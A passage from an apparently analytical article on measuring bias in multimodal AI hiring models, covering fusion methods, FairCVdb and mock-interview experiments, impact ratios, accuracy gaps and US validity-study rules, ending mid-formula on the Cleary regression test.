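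### How fusion could lead to either pattern

A late-fusion model with fixed weights can produce the unadjusted pattern. Suppose that it averages a text score and a video score, and that each equals true quality plus an independent error. The standard deviation of the text error is 0.6 in both groups, while that of the video error is 0.8 in group A and 1.9 in group B. The errors in the fused score then have standard deviations of

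$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.8^2} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.5^2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 \times 1.9^2} \approx 1.0$$

In the example above, adding the video lowers the model's error for group A from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises it for group B from 0.6 to 1.0. A vendor that tested the video mainly on people from group A would conclude that it makes the model more accurate.

A jointly trained model can learn how far to trust each signal. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) works out the ideal version for a college that combines grades, essays, test scores and other evidence. The college knows each applicant's group and how noisy each item is for that group. It weights each item by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and shrinks the total toward the average. Although it corrects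 perfectly for any bias, a selective college still admits fewer people from the group it measures less precisely, and is less likely to admit that group's most able members.

But an ideal model would do much better for group B than the shrunk scores in the table. Because group B's video is so unreliable, the model would give text 91 percent of the combined weight for group B and 64 percent for group A. At a cutoff of 1, it would select about 12.5 percent of group B and 13.4 percent of group A, a ratio of 0.93. The ratio would fall as low as 0.60 only if every useful signal were less reliable for group B, or if the model shrank the fused score without first changing the weights.

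A model can learn this sort of adjustment without data on applicants' group membership. It may use cues such as a dim picture or a muffled voice, or infer the group from other features. Giving it race or sex so that it can adjust the scores could violate the same ban. A model with few recordings from group B in its training data may instead learn weights that suit group A and apply them to everyone.

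The type of fusion does not by itself determine which pattern appears. A late-fusion model can also end with a trained step that shrinks scores. In the FairCVtest experiment by Swati and colleagues, it was late fusion that pulled scores toward the mean.

### Evidence from recorded interviews

In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues measured impact ratios and accuracy on the same real recordings. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mainly university students, and at least three trained raters judged how hireable each person seemed. For a fair comparison, they matched 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings. They then trained models on the words, the voice, the visible behavior, or all three, and identified who each model ranked in the top 10 percent.

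They measured accuracy with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks people exactly as the raters did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The last column below is the correlation for women minus the correlation for men.

| Model | Impact ratio | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Voice | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| All signals | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| All signals, features rescaled by gender | 0.81 | 0.10 |

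The word and voice models have the same impact ratio but different accuracy gaps. Rescaling the features separately for men and women lifted the combined model's average ratio above four-fifths without making its accuracy more equal. An employer that looked only at the ratio would not notice that the accuracy gap remained.

These are averages over 100 random ways of splitting the data, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Only about 52 people are in the top 10 percent, so replacing one man with a woman can move the ratio across the four-fifths line. The combined model was more accurate for women in all 100 trials, but Booth and colleagues cite an earlier interview study whose model was more accurate for men. Their results show that the two measures can give conflicting results on real recordings, but not which group a commercial product would score less accurately.

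### What the error is measured against

All of these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that someone knows the right answer. In the Booth study, the right answer was the average opinion of a few research assistants. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software, likewise counts candidates as qualified if humans, or humans and AI together, judge them to be. A model's label is the value it learns to predict. In hiring, the label might be job performance, a supervisor's rating, a past hiring decision or a synthetic score, and each has its own weakness.

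Job performance is closest to what an employer wants to know, but the employer sees it only for the people it hires. Suppose the employer in the first example hires everyone the model selects. It would find that 45 of 50 people from group A do the job well, compared with 28 of 45 from group B. It would never learn that it had rejected 22 qualified people from group B and only 5 from group A. It might even decide that group B's applicants are weaker, when both groups were equally qualified and the model was worse at choosing among group B's applicants.

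Supervisors' ratings are easier to collect, but they include the supervisors' prejudices. Past hiring decisions are even easier to collect, but a model trained on them learns the company's past preferences. Synthetic labels exist for every profile, but the researchers decide what counts as merit. Peña and colleagues deliberately built gender and ethnic bias into some of their synthetic labels to see whether models would learn it.

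Models do learn such biases, and their measured error can be low as a result. Suppose again that 50 of 100 applicants in each group are truly qualified. Past raters marked all 50 as qualified in group A but only 30 in group B. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. Measured against the ratings, it has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even though it misses 40 percent of group B's truly qualified applicants.

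A model that correctly selected all 50 qualified people in each group would look worse than the biased model in an audit based on the same ratings. The auditor would count 20 of its selections from group B as false positives, for a false positive rate of 29 percent, compared with zero for group A. Comparing selection rates correctly identifies the biased model here, because its impact ratio is 0.60 and the correct model's is 1.

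Labels can also be noisy without being biased toward any group. The raters in the Booth study agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the usual statistical rule, even a model that measured hireability perfectly would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.82 with their ratings, the square root of 0.67. If raters agree less about one group than another, a model will appear less accurate for that group even if it isn't.

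Raghavan and Kim suggest checking for biased labels by comparing the model that best predicts the label for one group with the best model for another. If the two differ sharply, people with similar qualifications may be getting different labels. They warn that technical methods cannot fully detect the problem, so a developer also has to find out who produced the labels and how.

### Why equal selection and equal accuracy can conflict

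Even with perfect labels, an employer often cannot equalize both selection rates and error rates across groups. If 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B are qualified, a perfect model selects exactly those applicants, and its impact ratio is 0.67.

To select 50 from each group, the employer has to reject 10 qualified people from group A and accept 10 unqualified people from group B. The true positive rate becomes 83 percent for group A and 100 percent for group B, and the false positive rates become 0 and 17 percent. The model now misclassifies 10 percent of each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when selection rates are equal, the error rate in at least one group is at least half the difference in qualification rates, so no method can get both groups below 10 percent here.

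The conflict also runs the other way. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the formula for the selection rate gives

$$s_A - s_B = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the selection rates can be equal only if the groups have the same share of qualified applicants or if TPR equals FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR is useless because it selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, reports the same result. With a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 10 percent in both groups, the model would select 58 people from group A and 42 from group B, for a ratio of 0.72.

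Some employers want scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70 percent of the applicants in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. A group's average score then equals the share of its applicants who are qualified. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out that if those shares differ between groups, the average scores must differ too.

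These results are less restrictive under the four-fifths rule, which does not require equal selection rates. Suppose half of group A is qualified, and the model selects 90 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified applicants in both groups. Group B then passes the rule if at least 37.5 percent of its applicants are qualified. The results also do not justify the unequal errors of the model at the start of this section. Its two groups were equally qualified, so it was mathematically possible for the model to have equal selection rates and equal error rates.

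### The case for relying on selection rates

Selection rates also have an advantage over error rates because they do not depend on a contested measure of merit. An employer accused of discrimination may have written the performance reviews that supposedly show its model is accurate. Raghavan and Kim, who criticize the four-fifths rule, accept that biased labels cannot distort selection rates, which are calculated without labels. They also note that unequal selection rates prompt the employer to explain the difference rather than take existing inequalities for granted. Requiring a plaintiff to prove unequal error rates first would often be unworkable, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

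This is a good reason to keep comparing selection rates, especially where nothing suggests that one group is less qualified. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses group shares in this way on the FairCVtest profiles, whose unbiased scores are balanced by gender. The argument is a much weaker reason to rely on selection rates alone, because they would not show that the first model rejected 22 qualified people from group B.

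The best time to measure accuracy is usually before the employer starts using the model. Raghavan and Kim explain that the developer at that point has labels for everyone in its test data and can compare accuracy by group, though it has to guess who will apply. Afterward, the employer knows who applied but has no outcomes for the people it turned away. A plaintiff who suspects unequal accuracy may therefore need the developer's test data as well as the employer's hiring records.

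## Experiments on how fusion changes scores across groups

The unequal errors in the previous section came mostly from invented figures. Employers rarely know applicants' true scores, so researchers who study such errors have either used artificial applicants with known scores or recorded mock interviews and asked people to rate them.

### The FairCVdb profiles

Three of the research teams discussed below used FairCVdb, the data set of 24,000 synthetic profiles behind FairCVtest. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first version, which had CV fields and photographs. In 2023 Peña and colleagues added names and short biographies. Each profile has one of two genders and one of three ethnic groups. The photographs show real people, and the biographies are real ones from the web, covering ten occupations in four sectors.

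The team matched photographs to profiles by gender and ethnicity, but matched biographies by gender alone. The biographies therefore reveal gender, through pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", but contain little information about the profile's ethnicity. This difference explains several of the results below.

The neutral score *T* of each profile comes from a formula:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i x_i + \alpha_s S + \beta$$

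The *x* values are the seven CV fields, *S* is how well the applicant's sector suits the job, the *α* values are weights, and *β* is a small random amount. The formula does not include the photograph, so a model that learned the formula perfectly would ignore the face.

Peña and colleagues also made two sets of penalized scores to imitate prejudiced recruiters. One lowers women's scores, and the other lowers one ethnic group's scores and raises another's. They trained their models on 19,200 profiles and tested them on the other 4,800, with nearly equal numbers from each group.

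### What the models learned from photographs and biographies

In the 2020 experiments, Peña and colleagues varied the inputs and labels and looked at the 100 highest scorers among the 4,800 test profiles. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, dividing one group's share of the top 100 by another's gives the impact ratio.

| Labels | Inputs besides the CV fields | Men and women | Impact ratio | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest impact ratio |
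|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Gender or ethnicity | 51 and 49 | 0.96 | 33, 34 and 33 | 0.97 |
| Penalized | Gender or ethnicity | 87 and 13 | 0.15 | 90, 9 and 1 | 0.01 |
| Penalized | None | 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 32, 34 and 34 | 0.94 |
| Penalized | Photograph | 77 and 23 | 0.30 | 53, 31 and 16 | 0.30 |
| Penalized | Photograph with sensitive information removed | 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 35, 30 and 35 | 0.86 |

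The model trained on penalized labels with only the CV fields selected men and women equally, because nothing in those fields revealed gender and the model could not learn to score women lower. Adding the photograph, whose features carry traces of gender, brought back most of the gap.

In the 2023 experiments, Peña and colleagues added the biographies and selected the top 1,000. To test how much information about each applicant the models contained, they also trained separate classifiers to predict gender or ethnicity from the values in the first layer after fusion. The last two columns give the accuracy of one such classifier, a support vector machine. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time for gender and 33 percent for ethnicity.

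| Model | Men and women (%) | Impact ratio | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 (%) | Lowest impact ratio | Gender guessed | Ethnicity guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 51.9 and 48.1 | 0.93 | 34.2, 35.0 and 30.8 | 0.88 | 65% | 54% |
| Penalized labels | 72.9 and 27.1 | 0.37 | 50.8, 30.4 and 18.8 | 0.37 | 90% | 76% |
| Penalized labels, sensitive information removed | 52.8 and 47.2 | 0.89 | 36.7, 32.7 and 30.6 | 0.83 | 54% | 49% |

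The model trained on neutral labels still held some information about gender and ethnicity, but its selections were nearly balanced because that information did not help it predict the scores. With penalized labels, the same information did help, and the network extracted more of it. An auditor who finds that a hiring model could identify women has therefore found a risk, but still needs to check whether the model treats them differently.

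### What removing sensitive information achieved

For the last row, the team deleted names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the biographies. For the photographs it used SensitiveNets, which trains the face features and penalizes those from which a second classifier can detect gender or ethnicity. These steps raised the impact ratio for women from 0.37 to 0.89 without changing the penalized labels.

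The correction worked less well for ethnicity. Peña and colleagues suggest that the CV fields act as a weak proxy for it. But in the 2020 experiment, a model with only the CV fields selected 32, 34 and 34 people from the three groups, so the fields revealed little about ethnicity there. Group 3's share was also almost the same after the correction (30.6 percent) as with neutral labels (30.8 percent). Part of the remaining gap may reflect which profiles were in the test set.

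It is unclear how much accuracy the model loses when the information is removed. The 2023 paper states that removing it raised the training loss, a measure of error, but the printed figures show a lower loss with the information removed (0.035 for gender and 0.044 for ethnicity) than with it kept (0.49 and 0.64). In any case, this loss measures distance from the penalized labels, and a model that stops penalizing women should move away from them. Neither paper reports the corrected model's error against the neutral scores, which would be more useful.

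### Early and late fusion on the same profiles

All the models above use early fusion, which combines the features before scoring. Swati and colleagues compared this with late fusion on the 2023 profiles. They trained one model on each modality, one early-fusion model on all three, and one late-fusion model that combines the three separate scores. They did this separately for neutral, gender-penalized and ethnicity-penalized labels. The first table shows each model's mean absolute error (MAE) against the labels it learned from.

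| Model | Neutral labels | Gender-penalized labels | Ethnicity-penalized labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV fields | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Biography | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.115 |
| Photograph | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| Early fusion | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| Late fusion | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.103 |

Early fusion is by far the most accurate. Late fusion is less accurate than the CV fields alone, and Swati and colleagues attribute this to the photograph model, which gave nearly everyone a score between 0.39 and 0.44 when trained on neutral labels. They call this over-generalization, but a photograph contains no information about the neutral score, so the model can do no better than give everyone a score near the middle. Late fusion combined these nearly identical scores with the others, which pulled the results toward the mean.

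The study also compares the groups' score distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*x*) is the share of men with score *x* and *Q*(*x*) the share of women, then

$$KL = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For ethnicity, the study gives the average over the three pairs of groups.

| Scores from | Gender, neutral labels | Ethnicity, neutral labels | Gender, gender-penalized labels | Ethnicity, ethnicity-penalized labels |
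|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.262 | 0.526 |
| CV fields | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| Biography | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.829 | 0.017 |
| Photograph | 0.012 | 0.032 | 1.842 | 0.973 |
| Early fusion | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.261 | 0.174 |
| Late fusion | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.481 | 0.206 |

With neutral labels, late fusion had the lowest divergence of any model, but the difference hardly matters in practice. The 2023 model of Peña and colleagues had a gender divergence of 0.019 with neutral labels, about the same as early fusion here, and its impact ratio for women was 0.93. With penalized labels, late fusion separates the groups more than early fusion does.

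The biography model shows a large gender gap and almost no ethnic gap. Swati and colleagues suggest that words about jobs may be more skewed by gender than by ethnicity. A simpler explanation is the way the biographies were matched, since they contain "he" and "she" but have no designed link to ethnicity.

### How late fusion can count a penalty twice

Swati and colleagues suspect that late fusion makes bias worse because each separate model learns the bias and the effects add up. We can use the FairCVdb formula to work out how this would happen. Let *A* be the part of an applicant's score that comes from the CV fields, *B* the part that comes from the applicant's sector, and *G* the gender penalty. We treat *G* as a fixed negative amount for women and zero for men. Apart from the random amount, the applicant's penalized label is *A* + *B* + *G*.

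The CV model sees only *A* and has to use average values, written *b* and *g*, for the rest. The biography reveals both sector and gender, while the photograph reveals gender alone. If each model makes the best estimate it can, the three scores are

$$A + b + g, \qquad a + B + G, \qquad a + b + G$$

and their plain average is

$$\frac{A + B + 2G}{3} + \text{a constant}$$

Late fusion divides the applicant's merits by three but the penalty by only one and a half, because two of the models apply it. If the penalty is 0.06, a woman needs merits worth 0.06 more than a man's to match his score in the original labels, and 0.12 more after late fusion.

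With neutral labels, *G* is zero. Every score moves two-thirds of the way toward the mean, which raises the MAE but leaves the ranking unchanged. An employer that selected the top 1,000 candidates would choose the same people as with the true scores, but one that used a fixed cutoff of 0.60 might select almost nobody. A high MAE for late fusion can therefore be a serious problem for employers that use a fixed cutoff and irrelevant to those that select by rank.

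By the same reasoning, late fusion should not double an ethnic penalty, since only the photograph reveals ethnicity. This fits the results, in which late fusion's divergence is nearly twice early fusion's for gender (0.481 versus 0.261) but only slightly higher for ethnicity (0.206 versus 0.174).

However, the late-fusion system cannot have been a plain average of exactly these three models. The mean absolute error (MAE) of an average can never exceed the average of the models' MAEs, which is 0.085 with gender-penalized labels, but late fusion's MAE is 0.090. The paper does not state how the system combines the models' scores, so the averaging calculation explains the pattern but does not reproduce the system.

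### Is early fusion fairer?

Swati and colleagues conclude that early fusion generally gives fairer outcomes with lower error. They have good evidence for the lower error but weak evidence for the fairness. With gender-penalized labels, the divergence is 0.261 for early fusion and 0.262 for the labels themselves, so the model has reproduced the bias in the labels almost exactly.

A rough conversion shows what this would mean for applicants. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is

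$$d = \sqrt{2\,KL}$$

This gives 0.72 for early fusion and 0.98 for late fusion. If an employer selected the top 1,000 of 4,800, the impact ratio for women would be about 0.36 with early fusion and 0.24 with late fusion. Both are far below four-fifths, though early fusion would do less harm here. The same conversion gives 0.32 for the penalized model that Peña and colleagues tested in 2023, slightly below its actual ratio of 0.37.

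The claim that early fusion mimics the labels for both gender and ethnicity holds only for gender. For ethnicity, early fusion's divergence is 0.174, a third of the labels' 0.526, and its MAE is roughly double that with neutral labels. The model treats the groups more equally here because it copies the labels less well, probably since it could not identify ethnicity reliably from the photograph.

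With gender-penalized labels, the model that used only the CV fields had a gender divergence of 0.011, far below that of either fusion method. Leaving out the inputs that revealed gender reduced the gap more than either fusion method did.

The study does not directly measure whether errors are larger for one group. It reports one MAE across all groups for each model and set of labels, and accuracy can differ greatly between groups even when the KL divergence is small. It also gives each result as a single value with no range, so some of the smaller differences might disappear if the researchers retrained the models.

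### Recorded interviews

Researchers raised concerns about fairness in video interviews a few years before these fusion experiments. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) treated interviewers' prejudices as measurement error in the ratings that models learn from. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) was, by its own account, the first study to examine fairness in the scoring of video interviews, and it checked its models for bias by race and gender.

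The mock-interview study by Booth and colleagues is the most useful of this early work because it tested words, voice and video both separately and together. The researchers counted words and phrases in the transcripts, measured loudness and other properties of the voice, and used software to track facial muscles and body movement. They combined the three types of data through early fusion, training a single model on about 6,000 features at once.

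The table adds video and gender detection to the earlier results. Accuracy is again the rank correlation with the human ratings, and a positive gap means the model was more accurate for women. Gender detection is the chance that a classifier using the same features would correctly identify the woman in a random pair of one man and one woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Gender detection | Impact ratio |
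|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Video | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All signals | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| All signals, gender-revealing features removed | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Adding voice and video to the words raised accuracy by only 0.01, but it more than doubled the accuracy gap between groups and brought the average impact ratio below four-fifths. This happened even with early fusion, where the model could have given the video no weight.

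If someone drew 52 people at random from the 262 men and 262 women, the lower selection rate divided by the higher would average about 0.82, and it would be below 0.8 in nearly half of the draws. The ratios of 0.87 and 0.76 are close to what random selection would produce. The video model's ratio of 0.52 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The accuracy gaps are also uncertain, because the 100 trials behind these averages reused the same 524 people and varied only the training. By the usual formula for comparing two correlations, the gap of 0.09 is about 1.3 standard errors, and the video model's gap of 0.15 is about 1.8. A new group of participants might show a smaller gap or none. The study's evidence that the video added almost nothing useful is stronger than its evidence that such models favor either gender.

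To remove information about gender, Booth and colleagues repeatedly deleted the ten features that helped most in predicting it. About two-thirds of the word features survived, but only 8 of the 125 voice features and none of the 250 video features did. The corrected model had no average accuracy gap and a ratio of 0.87, but it was almost text-only, and its accuracy had fallen from 0.46 to 0.38.

Rescaling the features separately for men and women backfired for the word features, raising gender detection from 0.73 to 0.99. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how men and women use language, but the rescaling itself probably caused it. Most phrases never occur in a given interview, and rescaling turns each phrase's zero into one number for all men and a different number for all women, which reveals their gender.

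### When a model widens a gap in the ratings

A companion study shows the opposite pattern, with nearly equal accuracy and unequal selection. For *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) trained models on mock interviews with 511 students. The hireability model was about as accurate for women as for men, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.44. If an employer selected the top 10 percent, the impact ratio would be 1.0 using the raters' scores and 0.70 using the model's scores, with men selected at the lower rate.

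The raters had scored women higher by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and the model widened this gap to 0.37. This may be partly because the model's scores ranged only from about 3 to 6, while the ratings ranged from 1 to 7. When a model compresses the differences between individuals but keeps the difference between groups, the group difference becomes larger relative to the spread of scores. Late fusion on FairCVdb has the same weakness.

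The researchers also trained models to predict six other traits. The models' scores gave a lower impact ratio than the raters' scores for five of them, and the same ratio for perceived intelligence. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.32 for openness and from 0.84 to 0.36 for extraversion. Only about 50 people were in the top 10 percent, so any one of these ratios could be far off, but the consistent direction suggests that the models were widening gaps in the ratings. An employer that finds no adverse impact in its human ratings therefore cannot assume that a model trained on them will have none.

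### Where face and speech software loses accuracy

Neither of these interview studies reports results by race, although some of the best-known failures of face and speech software are racial. Booth and colleagues note that face software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for white people, and that eye trackers have trouble with glasses and contact lenses. The research they cite on skin color tested software that guesses a person's gender, so the gap may be a different size for software that reads expressions. Still, an interview system has to find the face before it can measure anything about it.

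Researchers can also miss such failures when they clean their data. In the 733-person study, Booth and colleagues kept an interview only if the software could extract features from at least four of its six videos. This rule is sensible for training a model, but it removes the people for whom the software worked worst. An employer still has to make a decision about an applicant whose video fails.

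A scoring model may receive only the transcript of an interview, so speech recognition errors can affect its scores. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The 511-student study used an IBM recognizer for its transcripts. Recognizers have improved since then, so these figures should not be applied to current products.

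Transcription errors also affect phrases more than single words, and the interview models counted phrases of up to three words. If errors were independent, a three-word phrase would be transcribed correctly 53 percent of the time at an error rate of 19 percent, and 27 percent of the time at 35 percent. A model that gives higher scores for such phrases would miss most of those spoken by the group with the higher error rate, even if both groups' answers were equally good.

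The same problem can arise for anyone whose speech is uncommon in a recognizer's training data, including people with strong regional or foreign accents, people who stammer and some deaf speakers. Booth and colleagues cite speech impediments as one way information can be lost between a speaker and a listener. They add that internet bandwidth varies with income, so a poor connection can make recordings less accurate for some groups than for others.

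The weights used in fusion partly determine how much of such an error reaches the final score. *FairSSL* (2025), a paper on training multimodal models fairly, lists work that used weighted fusion to make humor recognition and cyberbullying detection fairer. Those tasks are very different from hiring, so the same weights may not suit an interview.

### Newer experiments with language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use newer language models, but they test only text and CV fields, not face or voice. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* rebuilt the FairCVdb scoring model on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that process each word in the context of the whole sentence. The researchers tried two ways of stopping it from learning a gender penalty. In one, they measured how much each word influenced the score, deleted words that seemed to stand in for gender, and retrained the model. In the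 other, they trained a second network to detect gender from the scoring model's internal features, and trained the scoring model to make that detection fail. They report that their approach prevented the models from reproducing the bias.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested how much gender information survives when a developer deletes names, pronouns and titles. The study used nine text models to turn the FairCVdb biographies into numbers, then trained a network to guess gender from those numbers and the CV fields. The network was right 97 to 99.5 percent of the time with the original biographies, and still right 74.5 to 80 percent of the time with the edited ones. The highest figure came from the larger of two OpenAI models, perhaps because it captures more of the text's meaning.

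These results make the correction by Peña and colleagues look less complete. After that correction, a classifier identified gender correctly only 54 percent of the time, but it used features from a model trained to score applicants, which may not have captured many of the clues to gender. In the new study, a network trained specifically to detect gender reached 74.5 percent accuracy, even with the same kind of word features that Peña and colleagues had used. A developer who finds little gender information in one layer of one model therefore cannot assume that the edited text is neutral.

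Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained scoring models that suppress gender information, using intermediate fusion. This helped mainly with the unedited biographies, and they recommend it in addition to editing the text, not as a replacement. Their study uses a better measure of fairness than the earlier fusion experiment. They trained the models on gender-penalized labels but used the neutral scores to identify the 100 best applicants. They then calculated the true positive rate for each gender, which is the share of the men or women among those 100 whom the model also placed in its top 100.

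*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used 572 real CVs from 11 occupations, scoring each against a job description for its occupation. The CVs contained no names, so the researchers could add names associated with different ethnic groups and see whether the score changed. They gave each CV names of only one gender, so that gender could not explain a difference between ethnic groups. This design isolates the effect of a name very well, but by itself it does not show whether the score was right, because a model could ignore names and still misjudge CVs from one group more often. The researchers used a separate data set to test validity.

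The new text experiments don't show whether current interview systems have closed the gaps found in 2021. Researchers can swap the name on a CV without changing anything else, but changing a person's apparent ethnicity in a video also changes the face, and perhaps the voice and how well the software can read both.

### What synthetic profiles leave out

FairCVdb is good for testing mechanisms. Experiments on it show that a network can detect gender in a photograph and use it, and that a late-fusion model can separate two groups more than the labels do. The size of the gaps depends on the penalty the researchers chose, and a larger penalty would have produced an impact ratio below 0.37. The ratio therefore doesn't estimate discrimination by any employer or product.

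The profiles are also simpler than real applications. Each combines a CV with an unrelated person's face and another person's biography. A real applicant's education, writing and manner of speaking are connected, which gives a model more ways to infer the applicant's background and makes it harder to remove one signal cleanly. The true score is a weighted sum, so an early-fusion model gains little from its ability to detect interactions between signals. The profiles contain no sound or movement, so there are no transcription errors.

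The groups in FairCVdb are equally large and equally qualified by design. In real training data, some groups may have few examples, which is one of the main reasons a model can be less accurate for them. FairCVdb also has only one scoring formula, while results can differ between jobs at the same employer, as the pymetrics data showed.

The most important limit of these profiles is that they aren't designed to produce unequal accuracy across groups. The formula adds the same kind of random variation to everyone's score, and no group's photographs or biographies are deliberately harder to read. A model trained on the neutral labels is therefore unlikely to make larger errors for one group. To study that problem, a researcher would have to introduce it, for example by blurring one group's photographs or garbling some words in its biographies, and then report errors and true positive rates for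 each group separately.

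## Job-relatedness, validity evidence and less discriminatory alternatives

Employers can't measure score errors as exactly as researchers with synthetic profiles can, but they can test a model's accuracy with a validity study, which they typically use in disparate-impact cases to show that the model is job related. A careful study can reveal that a model misjudges one group. In most cases, though, an employer needs such a study only if its selection rates already suggest adverse impact.

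### What a validity study of a fused model involves

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the other agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of validity study: criterion-related, content and construct. Each normally starts with a job analysis, which identifies the job's most important tasks and behaviors.

A criterion-related study tests whether people with higher scores perform better. For a customer-service job, the employer might keep the fused scores of the people it hires, wait a year, and correlate the scores with the share of complaints each person resolved. Scoring current employees instead is quicker. Under section 14B of the Guidelines, the scores generally count as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. That takes a correlation of about 0.28 with 50 employees but only about 0.06 with 1,000, and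 a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in performance. The agencies set no minimum correlation, but they look closely at a low one from a large sample if the procedure also has a large adverse impact.

Another problem is that training picks the weights that best fit one set of data, and some of that fit is luck. Section 14B(7) warns that such weights inflate validity estimates and suggests cross-validation, which means testing the model on people whose data was not used to train it. The combined interview model of Booth and colleagues used about 6,000 features from 733 people, so its accuracy on its own training data would have shown very little about its accuracy on new people.

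A content study shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A recorded exercise in which the applicant answers an angry customer could qualify if the job involves such calls. The agencies do not accept content evidence for traits such as personality, judgment or leadership, so it can't support a "confidence" score inferred from gaze. Content evidence also doesn't show that the scoring is accurate, because the software may transcribe the answer incorrectly even if the exercise is representative of the job.

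An employer that uses a trait score, such as a vendor's video score for emotional intelligence, needs a study of construct validity, which is the hardest kind of validity to prove. The employer has to define the trait, show that it matters for important parts of the job, and show that the score measures it. The agencies call this an "extensive and arduous effort" and normally expect it to include a criterion-related study.

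### Evidence for the video itself

A fused score can be valid even if one of its signals is worthless. Take the earlier late-fusion model, which weights text at 0.7 and video at 0.3. Suppose that text scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance and video scores have none. The correlation for the fused score is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.46$$

An employer could validate this score without noticing that the video had made it worse. The simplest check is to calculate the score's correlation with job performance with and without the video.

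If the whole selection process has an adverse impact, section 15A calls for validity evidence for each component that also has an adverse impact. Whether a blended video score counts as a component is unresolved, as discussed earlier, but an employer that keeps separate scores would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

Most employers would rely on the vendor's study. Section 7 allows this if the people in the study did substantially the same major work as the employer's own staff. The study should also examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the local labor market. If it doesn't, and the employer has too few staff to study fairness itself, the employer may still use the study until better evidence is available. Section 9 rules out promotional literature, testimonials and the seller's reputation as evidence of validity. The employer remains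 responsible for complying with the Guidelines no matter who did the research.

### *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*

The Supreme Court examined a weak validity study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, required applicants for its skilled lines of work to pass general ability tests. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that company officials carried out without him. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with supervisors' judgments of who did the better job.

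The Court found the study inadequate. The correlations were significant for some groups of jobs but not others. The company had not analyzed what skills the jobs needed, and nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of their promotion ladders, although the company used the tests to screen people for entry. Nearly all the employees in the study were white and all were experienced, whereas applicants were younger and mostly inexperienced, and many were not white.

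Developers of hiring models can easily repeat these mistakes. Pymetrics built each model from data on people who already held the job, and other developers train theirs on raters' opinions of interviews. The criticism of the sample matters most for video, because a study of employees whose faces and voices the software analyzes accurately provides no evidence about applicants whose faces and voices it analyzes poorly.

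Under section 14B(2) of the Guidelines, employers can still use supervisors' ratings after *Albemarle*, but they should develop the rating method carefully and check it for bias, especially when average ratings differ between groups.

### The fairness study and the regression test

Section 14B(8) also calls for a study of fairness. It says a procedure may be unfair if one group characteristically scores lower and the differences in scores "are not reflected in differences in a measure of ...". Psychologists usually test for this with a method T. Anne Cleary published in 1968, which checks whether a single regression line predicting performance from test scores fits both groups. She applied it to the college grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At one of them, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

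In its modern form, the test fits a single equation to everyone:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 g + b_3 xg$$

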